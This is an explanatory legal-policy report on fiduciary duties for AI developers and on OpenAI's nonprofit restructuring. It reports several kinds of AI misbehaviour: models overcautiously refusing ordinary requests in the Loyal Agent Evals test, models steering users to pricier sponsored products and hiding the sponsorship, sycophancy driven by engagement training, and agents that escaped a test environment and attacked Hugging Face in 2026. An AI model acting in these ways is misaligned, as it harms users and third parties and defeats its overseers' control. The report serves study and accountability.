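A duty of loyalty would most clearly affect what a company optimises for. Developers train assistants partly on human ratings of their answers, and they may also track how long people stay and whether they return. People tend to like hearing that they are right, so this kind of training can produce sycophancy, the habit of flattering and agreeing with the user. According to *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, a developer can have a conflict of loyalty when such measures shape how the assistant treats users. The standard responses to a conflict in fiduciary law are to eliminate it, neutralise it or stop acting as a fiduciary. A developer might drop time spent in the app as a training target, or keep the figure away from the team that decides how the model behaves. The conflict itself would be the breach, so a user would not have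 to prove an injury.

Erickson would let companies pursue engagement as long as the user's interests came first. A loyal chatbot would tell users when they were mistaken, admit uncertainty, and change its behaviour towards someone showing signs of distress. A chatbot that advised on small-business loans would have to disclose any money its operator took from payday lenders. Erickson accepts that this kind of loyalty could become overbearing. A chatbot that refused to discuss vaping because it is unhealthy would be treating adults like children, so he says it should warn them and then help.

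A duty of confidentiality would limit what companies could do with users' conversations. Genasci Smith and colleagues would let companies use data from an agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to another use, such as advertising or model training. Marks would bar companies from making money from the information or disclosing it without authorisation. *United States v. Heppner*, a federal case from February 2026, illustrates users' current position. A criminal defendant had used Claude on his own initiative to prepare material for his defence, and the court held that neither attorney-client privilege nor the protection for lawyers' working papers covered it. A duty of confidentiality would not by itself have changed the outcome, because privilege has its own rules, but it would have restricted what Anthropic could do with the material.

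The duty of care is less developed. Marks would require competence in proportion to what the company built the system to do and what the system can actually do. The Stanford brief would also require the agent to get the user's express approval before taking the riskiest actions. It opposes requiring human approval for every step, since people use agents to avoid that.

### A shopping agent on commission

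Suppose a user asks an AI agent to buy a good 55-inch television for under $800. Two sets fit the request equally well. One costs $600, and the other costs $780 and earns the agent's operator a 3% commission, or $23.40. The agent buys the $780 set, tells the user that it is the best match and doesn't mention the commission.

Under ordinary contract terms the user would have trouble showing a breach, because she asked for a television under $800 and got one that works. If the operator owed her loyalty, the secret commission would be a breach. She could claim the $23.40 commission even if the set was worth what she paid, and she would have a good argument for recovering the $180 she overpaid. The retailer might be liable too, since TeachPrivacy notes that the law also holds anyone who knowingly helps a fiduciary commit a breach responsible. In a 1965 case, a court held an insurance company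 liable for inducing a doctor to betray a patient's confidence.

The operator might try to solve the problem with a notice that it earns commission on some products. Erickson would accept disclosure for many conflicts but would want the operator to remove the more harmful ones or have the agent decline to answer. Genasci Smith and colleagues would require disclosure and also forbid steering that materially undermines the user's interests. A notice helps only people who have the time and knowledge to judge it, and someone who has delegated the shopping may never see the $600 set. Genasci Smith and colleagues give Amazon's shopping agent as a real example of the conflict. Amazon has an interest in keeping shoppers in its app and promoting its advertisers, and it doesn't tell users how the agent weighs its own products against others.

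The source of the agent's bias would also matter in court. If the operator wrote an instruction to prefer the partner's products, a user who sued could ask for the text. But if the operator used sales revenue as the training reward, the agent could have learned to favour products that earn commission without anyone writing such an instruction. To cover both cases, the duty would have to apply to the choice of training reward as well as to instructions.

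Few users would sue over $180, even if they found out. But if the same thing happened to 100,000 customers, they would overpay by $18 million in total and the operator would collect $2.34 million. The Stanford brief therefore opposes relying on private lawsuits alone. It recommends that Congress create the duty by statute and require companies to report harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act, from June 2026, would require agent providers to register with the FTC and would prohibit an agent from benefiting its provider to the user's detriment. The bill was still a discussion draft when the brief appeared in August.

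Marks thinks courts can begin recognizing the duty without legislation by applying their existing fact-based test, and that companies should not be able to disclaim it in standard terms. He disagrees with the Stanford brief less than it seems, because the brief's doubts about the common law concern agency, which requires the user to have control, while Marks relies on trust that the company has cultivated. His approach could produce a ruling sooner, but each user would have to prove her own reliance, which would probably make it hard to combine thousands of small claims. Erickson proposes fiduciary duty mainly as a principle for designers and does not assign its enforcement to any particular body.

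### Do AI systems behave loyally?

Tests suggest that many models will serve whoever writes their instructions. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, examined how language models handle conflicts between users and sponsors. *Just Ask for a Table* reports that most of the 23 models in that study recommended a sponsored flight at roughly twice the price when the operator gently nudged them. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, add that the models often concealed the sponsorship, and that some promoted payday loans when the operator's instructions told them to. A company could therefore give its chatbot such instructions, though these tests don't prove that any company does.

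Users can partly defend themselves. In *Just Ask for a Table*, a request of about thirty tokens (word fragments) reduced sponsored recommendations 47-fold on average across ten open-source models, and to zero on two OpenAI models. But a user has to suspect the problem before trying this, and it helps less when an agent buys without showing the alternatives.

*Loyal Agent Evals*, which Daniel Greenwood wrote for a Stanford project, tested how a model behaves when its instructions require loyalty to the user. Greenwood wrote a contract setting out the agent's duties and a file of the user's limits, such as $200 per purchase, and put both into the model's instructions. The model was then tested on 40 consumer scenarios and 7 business ones. Seven automatic checks tested for specific behaviour, such as asking for confirmation before buying, and a second language model judged whether the first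 had acted as a faithful agent should in each answer.

The tested model, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, satisfied the confirmation check in all 47 scenarios. The judge passed 33 of the 40 consumer answers (82.5%) and all 7 business answers. In all seven failures, the model refused a request it should have carried out. Asked what a 2018 Honda Civic was worth, it replied that it had no authority to value cars. It also declined to recommend a restaurant, apparently because it treated a list of approved shops as a list of everything it was allowed to discuss.

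The evidence on loyalty itself is thin. The conflict-of-interest check applied to only three of the 47 scenarios, and the model passed all three. Greenwood found that a scenario with no conflict to detect had been scored as a pass under an earlier version of the check, and he corrected the scoring. He tested only one small, now rather old model, and did not test long conversations or attempts to manipulate the model.

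Together with the advertising experiments, the results suggest that loyalty depends heavily on what the operator asks for, which is a good reason to place the duty on companies. Companies can also accept the duty voluntarily. Greenwood found no leading chatbot whose consumer terms included it, but suppliers of software to law firms often agree to act as the firms' confidential agents, because lawyers could otherwise lose the privilege that protects their clients' secrets.

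### More than two parties

Fiduciary law usually assumes that one party acts for another. Cheong and colleagues argue that AI agents don't fit this pattern. One company trains the model, another may host it, a third writes the surrounding software and instructions, and the user supplies the request. Each influences what the agent does, and the user has no contract with most of the companies. In the television example, the app's operator might blame the model, and the developer might blame the operator's instructions.

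They also argue that the agents themselves cannot perform a fiduciary's duties. An agent can't reliably explain why it made a choice, because the reasoning a model writes down is not a faithful record of how it reached its answer. It has difficulty predicting what a job will cost, and the computing used on the same coding task can vary thirtyfold between runs. No profession has settled what a competent AI agent would do, so a court has little basis for deciding whether one was careless. Liability cannot deter an agent either, because it has no money or reputation to lose.

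Placing the duty on companies answers the last point, since companies do have money and reputations. The findings about reliability may soon be outdated, as the paper acknowledges, but the problem of divided control is more lasting. An ERISA-style rule would help by making each company answerable for the part it controls, but somebody would still have to find out which company caused the bias. Cheong and colleagues suggest detailed logs and legal presumptions against a company that holds the evidence. Kolt (2026), who applies the law and economics of agency to AI agents, warns that monitoring and enforcement may not work well when systems make decisions that people cannot interpret, at great speed and scale.

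In the meantime, Cheong and colleagues want companies to tell users plainly that their agents are not fiduciaries. This is in tension with Marks's view that companies should not be able to disclaim the duty. One way to reconcile the two is to look at what users understood. A prominent warning that changed how people used a product might prevent a fiduciary relationship from arising, while a clause buried in the terms of a "personal financial adviser" would not.

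### When the user is the danger

Suppose the shopping agent is perfectly loyal, and the user asks it to get her money back by falsely telling the retailer that the television arrived broken. The lie would serve her interests. Under agency law, human agents must obey only lawful instructions and are personally liable to the people they defraud. Here the retailer would sue for fraud, but it could not rely on the duty of loyalty, which the operator owes to the user. Since the software cannot be liable, the retailer would also have to show that the user or one of the companies was responsible.

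The main weakness of user loyalty as a way of governing AI developers is that many of the harms people fear most from AI, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, would fall on people who never used the system. Cheong and colleagues warn that undivided loyalty to one user could be "actively dangerous", because an agent that put its user first in everything would ignore the developer's safety rules. A duty of confidentiality could add to the problem if it made a developer slower to report a user who seemed to be planning violence. Erickson would allow disclosure without permission in extraordinary circumstances such as criminal investigations, and any workable version of the duty would need a similar exception.

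Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, suggest designing AI systems to follow the law as well as the wishes of users and companies. An agent would refuse to make a fraudulent claim because a human would break the law by making it, whether or not the law applies to software. They describe this as a lower bound, and it would still allow many lawful harms. For example, an agent could help its user but harm restaurants by booking tables at ten of them for the same evening and cancelling nine at the last minute.

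Loyalty would not settle conflicts between users either. If two people's agents bid for the same flat and one company runs both agents, it cannot get the best result for both people. Trust law handles similar cases with a duty of impartiality. Benthall and Shekman explain that trustees need not treat all beneficiaries equally, but must not let self-interest or favouritism decide between them. The company could meet that standard by giving both bidders the same agent, and would breach it if it favoured a premium subscriber without telling the other bidder. Rival shops that lose sales to a biased agent would have no claim under any of these duties. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, an opinion piece about shopping agents, calls fiduciary standards a necessary starting point but probably insufficient, and recommends stronger antitrust enforcement alongside them.

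## Charity law and OpenAI's nonprofit parent

Duties to shareholders and users leave out most of the people a dangerous model could hurt. Charity law comes closer to covering them, because a charity exists to benefit the public, and a state attorney general can take its directors to court if they neglect that purpose. OpenAI began as a charity, and its parent is still one. In 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California used their powers over that charity to change how the company makes safety decisions.

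A charity must use its property for its purpose. Suppose a donor leaves a house to an animal shelter. The directors may sell the house at a fair price and spend the money on animals, but they may not give it to the chair's brother or turn the shelter into a hotel to make more money. In the 1967 California case Lynch v. Spilman, a nonprofit had allegedly handed charitable assets to its own members for nothing, according to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from the company's lawyers to California's attorney general.

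The ban on private gain means that a charity may not have owners who take its profits, and may not pay insiders more than their work or goods are worth. It still allows a charity to pay market salaries and to own a business. The Mozilla Foundation, for example, controls the company that makes the Firefox browser.

A charity has no shareholders, so its directors owe their loyalty to its purpose and to the public it serves, though they have considerable discretion over how to pursue that purpose. Since the public cannot supervise them directly, the attorney general does. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the attorney general as the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general also supervises charities from other states that do business or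 hold assets in California, so both attorneys general supervise OpenAI's parent, a Delaware nonprofit based in San Francisco.

### The structures of 2015 and 2019

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The founders expected to fund the nonprofit with donations, but computing costs soon made that unrealistic. OpenAI says that GPT-3 (2020) needed over 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1 (2018).

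In 2019 the board therefore created a for-profit company under the nonprofit, in which investors and employees could hold stakes. The company capped their returns, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. An investor who put in $10 million under a cap of ten times, for instance, could receive at most $100 million. OpenAI warned investors that its duty to the mission came before any obligation to make a profit, and that it might never make one.

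The nonprofit's board managed the for-profit company, so investors could not vote directors out. On paper, this structure protected the mission from investors better than a public benefit corporation could. Sam Altman, the chief executive, also told the US Senate in 2023 that the nonprofit alone would govern AGI technologies, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) from Not For Private Gain, a campaign by a former OpenAI employee and lawyers from two advocacy groups.

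### The board's defeat in November 2023

The board used its power in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman and removed Greg Brockman, another founder, as a director. Staff threatened to move to Microsoft, which soon brought Altman back. Reuters reported at the time that investors were considering suing the board. The investors would probably have had a weak case, since OpenAI had told them in advance that the mission came first.

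OpenAI's directors had the power to dismiss Altman as chief executive, but they reversed the decision because the staff were ready to resign. Charity law barred the directors from putting investors ahead of the mission, but it could not stop the staff from leaving. A director loyal to the mission therefore had to consider what the charity would still control without them. She could have voted in good faith to bring Altman back for that reason, so an attorney general would have struggled to show that the reversal breached her duty.

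The *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), from a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations, argued that money motivated the employees' support for Altman, since they held stakes in the company. OpenAI called this an "outrageous claim" with no evidence behind it and said the support was genuine. The two motives are hard for outsiders to separate, because an employee could believe in Altman's leadership and also want to sell shares at a higher price.

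OpenAI added five independent directors in the following months, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and opened a hotline for whistleblowers. Microsoft had a non-voting observer on the board for less than a year and gave up the seat in July 2024. OpenAI's lawyers present these changes as evidence of a stronger nonprofit. Some of them probably are, but future directors who consider dismissing a chief executive will also remember that most of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 lost their seats.

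### From the December 2024 plan to the closing

OpenAI still needed money, and its lawyers wrote that many potential investors had declined to invest because the structure did not offer ordinary shares. Those who did invest made their funding conditional on a change to it. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan for a public benefit corporation to run the business, while the nonprofit would "pursue charitable initiatives in sectors such as health care, education, and science". Under this plan, the nonprofit would have become a rich foundation with only a minority shareholder's say over AI models.

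Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review in October 2024, when news of the plan first came out. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also investigated. The Markup (2025) reported that Meta urged Bonta to stop the plan, arguing that startups would otherwise enjoy a nonprofit's tax status until they began making money. Both Meta and Elon Musk were competitors of OpenAI, and Musk was also suing it and offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit in February 2025. The petitioners of April 2025 were harder to dismiss as commercial rivals. They argued that OpenAI had already let charitable assets pass into private hands, and they wanted Bonta to have the assets valued and given to independent charities.

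On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice credits "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general for the decision. After five more months of negotiation, Bonta's office and OpenAI agreed on a memorandum dated October 27, and the restructuring closed the next day.

### OpenAI's defence

In their letter to Bonta of May 15, 2025, OpenAI's lawyers argued that the nonprofit had never diverted charitable assets. They said its assets were mainly its stakes in the for-profit company. It had received some of those stakes in 2019 in exchange for property it transferred to the company, at a value supported by an independent valuer. The lawyers also argued that the profits of employees and investors were not an improper private benefit, because OpenAI could not build safe AGI without paying people to work on it and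 invest in it.

The petitioners had compared the plan to the 1990s conversions of nonprofit health providers into companies. OpenAI replied in its letter that those cases relied on a California statute about health facilities, and that in any case the nonprofit was not converting, since it would keep control. More broadly, OpenAI argued that if it could not raise money as its rivals did, companies with no charitable mission would build AGI first.

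The point about fair value is a good answer to the charge that somebody took the charity's property, but a weaker answer to the complaint about control. A valuer estimates what a stake would sell for, which is a poor measure of the worth of being able to turn down a profit. The competition argument has some force, because a nonprofit without computing power would have had little influence over how anyone built AI, but the same argument could justify almost any change that brought in money.

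The letter also helps show what the attorneys general achieved. In May, OpenAI described directors who would only balance interests as the directors of any Delaware public benefit corporation must. By October, it had agreed to stricter terms.

### The memorandum with California

Those terms are in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). In substance, the nonprofit made promises about the new structure, and Attorney General Bonta agreed in return not to object to it.

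The nonprofit holds a special class of stock, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint the public benefit corporation's directors and the power to remove them. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission or to sell itself or its material assets. With some exceptions, it also needs approval to issue shares that can vote in director elections. Only the nonprofit's board can decide to give up the Class N stock, and the memorandum does not forbid it to do so.

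The most unusual term requires the company's directors to decide safety and security issues by the mission alone, giving no weight to shareholders' financial interests or anything else. Delaware law lets a company's charter change how its board exercises its powers, and OpenAI's charter now contains this rule. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh the fault in the invoice-approving model against the revenue from releasing it on time, but OpenAI's directors may not count that revenue for its own sake.

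They might still count it indirectly. The mission is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, and the OpenAI Charter, the company's published statement of principles, holds that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective. A director could argue that a quick release serves the mission by keeping OpenAI in front. The rule bars a board from acting out of greed, but it does not specify how cautious the board must be.

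The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The committee's authority covers how OpenAI develops and deploys models. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. A separate contract between the nonprofit and the company gives the committee its right of approval. Some details of that right are in a board resolution of September 2024, which Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish.

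Other terms deal with supervision:

- The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a cut in its own Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California.
- Members of a nonprofit board committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter.
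- The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission every year, which is more than Delaware's statute requires.
- The attorney general can hire experts to review a proposed change and send the nonprofit the bill.

The 21 days give the state time to go to court, but not a veto. Disputes about the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's consent. The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach, so a judge would have to decide the remedy. Its only parties are Attorney General Bonta and the nonprofit, so if the company broke a term, Bonta would probably have to start by asking the court to make the nonprofit use its control over the company.

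Some of the bargaining was about California's interests rather than humanity's. The memorandum opens with several paragraphs on jobs and tax revenue. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta listed OpenAI's commitment to stay in the state among his achievements. The commitment may not have harmed the mission, but it is a reminder that the attorney general, who represents all of humanity, answers to California's voters.

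### Delaware's conditions

Jennings obtained largely the same commitments in a Statement of No Objection. Her office hired the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyse the deal, and one of her aims was fair treatment for the nonprofit, both in money and in access to OpenAI's technology. Under the Delaware Department of Justice's conditions, the nonprofit can use the company's research, models and employees for its own work, and the state receives advance notice of significant governance changes. At least two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, had to be off the company's board within a year.

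Delaware's agreement was essential because both the nonprofit and the company are Delaware corporations, and Delaware law defines their directors' duties. Jennings told the Financial Times that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

### How much control the nonprofit kept

Not For Private Gain compared the outcome with both the old structure and the December 2024 plan. Its main points follow.

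| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit controls the business | Yes, as manager | No | Appoints directors and approves safety and security decisions |
| Attorneys general can oversee the business through the charity | Yes | No | Yes, within the nonprofit's powers and the agreed terms |
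| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9–19%, from press reports | 26%, plus a warrant |

The campaign concluded that the result was a substantial improvement on the plan but a significant downgrade from what OpenAI had before. That seems fair. The mission lost its priority in areas such as lobbying, which can greatly affect public safety. The memorandum doesn't expressly treat lobbying as a safety issue, so directors may weigh profit when they decide which laws to oppose.

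A more immediate problem is that the two boards consist of nearly the same people. When the restructuring closed, Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the company's board. The others, as nonprofit directors, must appoint and supervise themselves as company directors, and dismiss themselves if necessary. The memorandum requires them to take annual training on their duties to each board, which may help a conscientious director notice a conflict but cannot eliminate it. If most of them came to think mainly as company directors, their power to appoint the company's board would protect them from shareholders without benefiting the public.

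The company's shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, although no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share carries one vote and the nonprofit votes its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it, which makes removal unlikely for now. If new share issues cut the nonprofit's stake to 15%, the figure would fall to about 78%. Only the nonprofit can choose replacements for any directors the shareholders remove.

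The nonprofit's stake was worth about $130 billion at the closing, which implies that the whole company was worth $500 billion. The nonprofit also received a warrant, a right to additional shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. If the number of shares stayed the same, a tenfold rise would make the company worth $5 trillion. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers or the details of the old profit caps, so outsiders cannot tell whether the nonprofit got a good price for giving up its right to all profits above the caps.

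Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant could make the safety committee favour speed when the public would be better off with caution. The proceeds would go to the charity rather than to the directors, and OpenAI has announced a $25 billion commitment to health and to making society more resilient to AI. This may make the bias harder to resist, because a director who approves a model of doubtful safety can reason that the proceeds will help cure diseases.

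### The weaknesses of both forms

A hybrid of charity and company may have the defects of both. The owners of an ordinary company watch its managers closely because their own money is at stake, but their aim is profit. A charity can put its purpose ahead of profit, but it can't sell shares and has no owners to monitor its directors. In a hybrid, neither investors nor the public can be sure that the directors will work for them.

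OpenAI's history offers some evidence for this view. Some investors turned the company down because of its 2019 structure, and others demanded changes to it. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' assessment of the new structure after its first year, says it was "never realistic" to expect the same directors to put the mission ahead of higher valuations.

But the argument is weaker than it seems, because the hybrid, though flawed, still looks better for the public than most other structures available to a company that needs tens of billions of dollars. A pure charity could not have paid for the computing power, and the attorneys general would have had no reason to negotiate over the board of a company with no charitable parent. xAI gave up its status as a benefit corporation without needing any attorney general's consent, while two states spent more than a year reviewing the same kind of decision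 at OpenAI.

### The committee and the attack on Hugging Face

A serious test came within nine months, in July 2026, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Bonta later filed a lawsuit alleging that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI has said it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

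The committee is best known for its power over releases, which would not have helped here because nobody had proposed to release the models. Its wider authority over development did apply, and it could have required stronger isolation or closer monitoring if it had known the tests were dangerous. It is unclear what the committee knew or what it did afterwards. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, writes that the committee has the final say on releases and that Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by early September. OpenAI had released its Astra model the week before, so the committee presumably allowed that release.

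Part-time directors cannot follow thousands of experiments by themselves. Not For Private Gain warned in 2025 that the committee needed full-time staff and outside experts. The memorandum gives the nonprofit a right to whatever company staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and lets the nonprofit's board settle disagreements with the company. The nonprofit could therefore hardly blame the company if the committee lacked staff. But the memorandum does not require the nonprofit to staff the committee properly, although the *OpenAI Report Card* claims that it does.

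The committee also depends on what the company's safety teams find. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from new models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

On September 9, Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training models on human feedback, joined the nonprofit's board and the committee. He does not sit on the company's board, and his appointment met the deadline for a second such director about six weeks early. In Christiano (2026), *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he wrote that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He added that his joining neither endorsed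 nor criticized OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge developers by results it can verify from outside.

His appointment is the best sign so far that the nonprofit takes its new role seriously. It brought the number of directors who serve only the nonprofit to two out of eleven. The two directors who joined in July, the finance executives David Vélez and Robin Vince, sit on both boards.

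### The attorneys general after the deal

Bonta's critics wanted him to act before the attack. In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, asked him to revisit the agreement in light of evidence from the trial of Musk's lawsuit. Russell's *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* reports that the coalition also asked him to investigate a contract with the chip company Cerebras. The *OpenAI Report Card* puts the contract at $20 billion and notes that Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo owned shares in Cerebras.

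If a charity bought $20 billion of equipment from a company its directors partly owned, an attorney general would want to know whether the price was fair. Charity law applies less directly here because the buyer was OpenAI's business. Bonta would have to ask whether the nonprofit's directors, some of whom owned shares in the seller, had supervised OpenAI's business properly.

After the attack, Bonta opened a formal investigation, and at the end of September he served a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16 he sued the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the company. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models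 it knew were dangerous, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, it had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents.

Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, and to make each defendant pay $2,500 for every violation. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

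The suit alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, claims that Bonta could have brought against any developer, with or without a charitable parent. A case under charity law would be less practical because it would mostly concern whether the nonprofit's directors were loyal and careful, and they could answer that they had honestly used their judgment. Consumer law lets the state challenge the company's conduct directly and collect penalties. Charity law gave the state the most leverage in 2025, when OpenAI could not safely close the deal without the state's agreement.

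In the memorandum, OpenAI agreed to give Bonta's office timely information about its operations. The complaint alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. If that is true, Bonta could also argue, in the same San Francisco court, that OpenAI broke the agreement. Signing the memorandum did not stop him from suing, because it reserves all his other rights. Since the Foundation is a defendant, any penalties it paid would come out of the charitable assets that Bonta is responsible for protecting.

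At least eight other states had already sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, report that the Federal Trade Commission, a Senate subcommittee, a coalition of attorneys general, and individual attorneys general in states including Alabama and Montana have opened inquiries into the Hugging Face attack. They warn that talk of "rogue" agents distracts from managers' decisions. Under charity law, too, the useful question would be what the nonprofit's directors knew about the tests and how they responded.

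### Preparing to sell shares to the public

OpenAI has meanwhile been preparing to list on the stock market. Ten state attorneys general wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates share listings, asking it to examine Altman's business dealings before the listing, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. They were acting to protect investors, whose interests charity law is supposed to rank below the charity's purpose.

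A listing would not by itself trigger the 21 days' notice required by the California memorandum, so long as control, the mission, the Class N rights and the headquarters stayed as they are. It could still weaken the nonprofit gradually. New shares would dilute its 26% stake and its ability to block the removal of a director. More shareholders would also have standing to sue over how the board balances profit against the public benefit, because the lower threshold for listed companies would apply. Most who sued would presumably complain that the company had earned too little. If it had earned less because the board held back a model on safety grounds, the directors would have an unusually good defence, since OpenAI's charter forbids them to consider shareholders' financial interests in such a decision.

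## Who may sue to enforce a charitable purpose

The attorneys general of Delaware and California could bargain with OpenAI in 2025 because either could have sued to enforce its charitable purpose, which very few other people can do. OpenAI's mission is intended to benefit all of humanity, but if a member of the public sued because she believed OpenAI had abandoned it, a judge would almost certainly dismiss her case for lack of standing, without considering whether she was right.

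A child who inherits money in trust can sue the trustee because the money is meant for her. Nobody has a comparable claim to a charity's property. If anyone could sue on the public's behalf, a hospital that closed a ward might be sued by a former patient and then by a rival hospital, even if it had settled with the patient, and it would pay its lawyers with donations. The law therefore leaves the decision to sue mostly to the attorney general, who can also settle on everyone's behalf.

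When only the attorney general can sue, nothing happens if the attorney general is too busy or doesn't want to act. California's Supreme Court addressed this in 1964, in Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons, by allowing a charity's trustees to sue as well. The court wanted to protect charities from "harassing litigation", but it saw little danger of that from trustees, who are few and already responsible for running the charity. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who heard Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, reviewed this history in a January 2026 ruling, published by FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*.

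### The people with standing

Section 5142 of the California Corporations Code now lists who can sue over a breach of charitable trust. According to OpenAI's (2025) brief against Musk, the list includes the charity itself, its officers and directors, the attorney general, and anyone with a "reversionary, contractual, or property interest" in the assets. A donor has a reversionary interest if they get the gift back when the charity breaks the terms of the gift. For example, a family might give a town land for a park on the condition that the family gets it back if the town builds on it.

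The attorney general can also let a private person, called a relator, bring the case. Musk applied to be one, and California's attorney general refused.

Directors are probably the most useful of those who may sue, because they see what the public doesn't. A director of OpenAI's nonprofit who thought the others were neglecting the mission could sue them. But OpenAI argues in its brief that the California cases deny standing to past directors. On that reading, the directors who lost their seats after dismissing Sam Altman could no longer have sued as directors.

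In Delaware, who may sue depends largely on whether the charity is a trust or a corporation. The state's trust code gives settlors a right to sue, but this does not help donors to OpenAI's parent, which is a corporation. In Oberly v. Kirby (1991), which OpenAI cites, the Delaware Supreme Court described a founder's gift to a charitable corporation as outright, subject only to the limits in the charter and bylaws, so a donor in that position has no separate terms to enforce.

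OpenAI argued that section 5142 did not apply to it because the law of the state of incorporation governs a corporation's internal affairs. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed because OpenAI had its headquarters, its charitable assets and most of its activity in California. If other judges follow her, section 5142 will apply to a nonprofit that runs an AI developer from San Francisco even if the nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware.

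### When a donation creates a trust

Donors are the most disputed group. Most make an outright gift, which the charity may spend on any of its purposes, and they have no more right to sue afterwards than anyone else. A gift creates a trust only if the donor intended to create one, the trust has property to hold, and its purpose is charitable. The Restatement of Trusts, the leading American summary of trust law, distinguishes a gift for a hospital's "general purposes", which creates no trust, from a gift to support medical research, which does.

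Under the 1959 edition of the Restatement, even a donor could not sue to enforce a trust merely because he had set it up, but the 2012 edition said he could. OpenAI pointed out that no California court had expressly adopted the change, and that federal trial judges there had not let donors sue without a reversionary interest. Gonzalez Rogers replied that California courts treat the newer edition as an update of the older one and need not adopt it phrase by phrase.

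She also relied on a 2005 case in which a foundation paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). If UCLA broke the terms, the money would go to another medical school. UCLA failed to appoint anyone qualified, and the court let the foundation sue. OpenAI argued that this foundation, unlike Musk, had kept a reversionary interest. The judge answered that the money would have gone only to another school, never back to the foundation.

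Unlike the foundation, Musk had no written agreement. At a hearing in February 2025, the judge said Musk's donations were "just a lot of money" to hand over "on a handshake" (Fortune, 2025). A one-page agreement on what would happen to the money if OpenAI stopped being a nonprofit would have spared him much of the argument that followed.

### Musk's donations and his lawsuit

Musk co-founded OpenAI and co-chaired it with Altman. He gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, mostly in quarterly payments of $5 million that stopped in 2017, and $12.7 million went on office rent. Before the first payment, he wrote to Altman that governance was "critical" and that he didn't want to fund something that went in the wrong direction, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026).

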